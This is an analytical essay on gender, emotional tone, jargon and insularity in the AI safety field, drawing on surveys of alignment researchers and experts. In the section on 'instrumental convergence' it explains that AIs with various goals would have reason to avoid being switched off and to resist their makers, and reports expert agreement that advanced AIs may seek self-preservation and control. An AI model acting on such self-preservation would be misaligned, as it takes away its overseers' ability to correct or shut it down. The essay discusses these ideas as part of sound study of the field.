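Gender comes up in arguments about AI risk as an accusation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Only one speaker held that talk of existential risk reflects "male status anxiety" rather than an objective assessment, while six argued that complacency and denial delay work on safety. Like "wimp", the accusation gives listeners a reason to dismiss a claim without examining it, even though the insecurities of the men making the claim don't affect whether AI could kill everyone.

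### Who gets called emotional

The physicist lost standing for mentioning the dead, but Yudkowsky and Soares put death in the title of a book and remain two of the most prominent people in their movement. Among people who worry about AI, speaking plainly about mass death evidently does not disqualify a speaker.

The people who treat fear as a sign of poor thinking are mostly outside the movement. In *Why They Disagree*, two speakers attribute public fear of AI to fiction and culture, and another compares talk of doom to a new religion. This partly reverses the roles in Cohn's story, because here the people counting the deaths are the ones others call irrational.

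A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), offers a small test of whether emotion counts against an argument. Field gave each participant one of four short readings. An excerpt by Stuart Russell, which summarizes the case for worrying about alignment, got the most favorable response. Aschenbrenner's forecast, which Field chose as a vivid and "emotionally resonant" scenario, got a less favorable one, and one participant complained about a reading's "usual dramatic narrativization of events". The differences were not statistically significant, and Russell's reputation as a famous professor may have helped him more than his tone.

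The closest thing to Cohn's own testimony is *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa 2026), for which three graduate students recorded 16 hours of conversation over six months about feeling out of place in AI research. They draw on feminist standpoint theory, which holds that people in marginalized positions can see things about power that others miss. They describe two habits among researchers that Cohn would recognize: dismissing critics as naive, emotional or not technical enough, and keeping an emotional distance from their own work so that they can tolerate the harm it does.

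One of their examples began with news reports that armies were using computer vision, which enables machines to interpret images. They asked other students and senior researchers how they reconciled their work with this military use. The students were curious but detached. The senior researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology, and some warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person". Nobody in the account calls them emotional. They feared seeming naive, and say they felt cared for even when the advice didn't help.

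Their paper is about AI research in general and the harm it already does, so it is only indirect evidence about people who discuss extinction. Like Cohn's account, it is also weakened by its reliance on experiences that the observers chose and interpreted themselves. Still, it suggests that the detachment she described can develop without sexual imagery, and in people whose work has no obvious connection with weapons.

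Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that walking to the labs and burning them down would be a "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the wording. The case is poor evidence that the movement disqualifies people for showing emotion, because the center would presumably also have parted with someone who proposed arson calmly.

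### How many women there are

If the language of AI risk keeps women out, they should make up a smaller share of AI safety than of AI generally, and they do, at least among established researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that men outnumbered women nine to one among about 125 alignment researchers. MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, responded with its own figures. For comparison with AI generally, the World Economic Forum (2025) cites LinkedIn data on people who list AI engineering among their skills.

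| Group | Men per woman | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 8% |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 survey | 9 | 10% |
| MATS applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 18% |
| MATS scholars, winter 2023–24 | 4 | 20% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |
| People with AI engineering skills on LinkedIn, 2025 | 2.4 | 29% |

Women made up a slightly larger share of the scholars MATS accepted that winter than of its applicants, so selection did not keep their number low. By the following summer, the share of women among applicants was nearly as high as among AI engineers in general. Women are scarcest in senior positions, which may reflect who entered the field years ago. These counts are more than two years old and come from a small field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers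 in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, so newcomers could change the ratio quickly.

None of this shows that vocabulary is the cause. The numbers would look the same if women had stayed away because of the work, the social circle or the lack of women already there. Transformer suggests that women may also stay away because the field gives low priority to the social and economic harms that many of them care about. It cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. In a California survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 8 percent of women supported government use of AI for personal or community decisions, compared with 16 percent of men. But in the Seismic poll, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. If more women joined the field, its members might therefore discuss different dangers without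 becoming more worried about extinction.

Cohn would not expect having more women in the field to be enough to change how people talk, because newcomers of either sex have to adopt the existing manner to be heard. *The Consensual Straitjacket* (2019), from the think tank New America, looks at four decades of women's experience in nuclear security. Its title comes from Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, who used the phrase to describe how the disadvantages of being a woman and of holding unusual views combine to restrict new ideas. Nobody seems to have collected comparable testimony from women in AI safety, so it is unclear whether they have to talk like the men.

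### Safety people and ethics people

A group can also exclude people by treating their words as belonging to a different subject. In October 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* that vocabulary distinguished the camps in the AI debate. People who feared extinction spoke of "safety", people concerned with discrimination and exploitation spoke of "ethics" or "integrity", and others spoke of national security or economics. Schneier and Sanders admitted that nobody had taken a census, but noticed that many leaders of the ethics camp were women, people of color, or gay or transgender people.

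If they were right, a meeting on "AI safety" could leave out most of the women who study AI's dangers without anyone calling them emotional. This resembles Cohn's finding that the word "peace" marked the speaker as an activist. The exclusion is less severe here, because the ethics camp had its own journals, conferences and audience, and Schneier and Sanders describe both camps as ignoring or attacking each other.

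The boundary has since become less clear. The 2026 study of 75 company safety documents counts equitable access as part of safety, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the word in a critique of anti-Black racism. It criticizes companies for designing their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the communities that AI affects. Since the frameworks require action only at set thresholds, a harm with no threshold, such as discrimination, can remain outside them even when everyone agrees that it is bad. Companies can deal with it under other policies, but it then has a lower standing than the dangers named in the frameworks.

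Most feminist writing on AI is about subjects other than the vocabulary of catastrophe. *The Gender Code* (2025), for example, reviews what international governance documents say about biased systems and the shortage of women in AI. So hardly anyone has yet argued in detail that the language of AI risk in particular silences women.

### "Instrumental convergence"

The survey that included the four readings was mainly about whether AI experts know the terms safety researchers use. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers. Only 87 reached the last part.

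One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. An AI with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess, for example, both have a reason to avoid being switched off. Much of the case for expecting a misaligned AI to resist its makers depends on this idea. The table gives the share of respondents who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

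| Term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Markov random fields (a machine-learning concept) | 41% |

Another 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, which understates how many had.)

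People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Those familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion.

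Field concludes that some skeptics may not have encountered the arguments. A skeptic could answer that the terms keep out competent critics. On this view, a professor who has spent twenty years building learning systems may have a good objection, but safety researchers will not take it seriously if the professor has never heard of coherent extrapolated volition. The strategists did not take Cohn's questions seriously when she asked them in plain English, although the questions were no less complicated.

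The survey gives each side some support. About half the respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Since only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, at least 14 percent must have accepted something close to the idea without knowing the term. They had thought about the danger, or at least found it plausible when Field put it in ordinary words, so not knowing the jargon is weak evidence that someone doesn't know the subject. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for skepticism, reading an argument should have changed some minds. The readings barely changed anyone's views, but the test was weak because respondents spent only a few minutes on a short excerpt, and only about 22 people did each reading.

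Neither side can infer a cause from the correlation. Safety researchers know the terms because they use them at work, and many of them chose the work because they were already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that also funded the survey. They were somewhat less familiar than the other respondents with the harder machine-learning concepts, so both groups had gaps in their knowledge. The answers also predate most of the past two years' progress in AI, and more experts may know the terms now.

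Finding out whether jargon decides who is heard would require sending safety researchers the same objection in two versions, one in their vocabulary and one in plain English, and comparing the replies. Field measured what the experts knew and believed, but not how others treated them.

### A small circle with an open door

Safety researchers have complained that their own field is closed. In a 2024 survey, 17 prominent researchers named "being too insular" and "overly theoretical argumentation" among the field's biggest mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who live with, work with and date one another in a few neighborhoods. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, a typical answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with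 me." Others said they didn't know how to write such papers, which shows that academics also have a specialized language that outsiders find hard to use.

The separation between research communities can waste effort. Researchers who study how computers process language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, "reinvent" methods that already exist. When a field uses its own terms, its researchers are less likely to notice earlier work that uses different ones. The separation can also make outsiders suspicious. Naomi Saphra, who works on interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' old attitude toward alignment researchers to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". In such a group, a high p(doom) can signal membership, and using "instrumental convergence" correctly presumably can too.

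But the vocabulary of AI risk is much easier to learn than that of nuclear strategy was. Cohn needed a place at a workshop and then a year at a university center to learn hers, and the target list was secret throughout. Anyone can look up "pivotal act" or "takeoff" on public websites that explain such terms, and Field defines each of the survey's safety terms in a sentence. Researchers post findings on LessWrong, where outsiders can read them for free and argue in the comments. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, so the jargon does not deter everyone.

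People who can read a discussion may still have no say in it. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits members who have gained "significant trust" from existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Any serious forum needs some filter, and people can earn this trust by posting good work on the open site, LessWrong. But existing members decide what counts as good work, and they may find it easier to recognize when it uses their own vocabulary.

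Some insiders also doubt that wider participation would help. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he is wary of discussing existential risk with people who may lack the background to contribute productively. Akshyae Singh, who runs an eight-week program for people who make videos about AI safety, thinks the danger is easy to explain, even to Singh's parents. In Singh's view, specialists make it unintelligible because they regard explaining it as a nuisance.

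Glossaries don't answer Cohn's deeper objection, because she did learn the strategists' language, and learning it made her stop thinking about the dead. A glossary helps outsiders talk like insiders. Singh's program instead makes translation the job of the people who know the terms, as did a reading group that Raman and colleagues joined at Stanford. Its members came from computer science, education, sociology and other fields, so they couldn't assume the others knew their terms and explained them as they went. This slowed the conversation down, and the three students found they could criticize a paper's assumptions without worrying about how they sounded.
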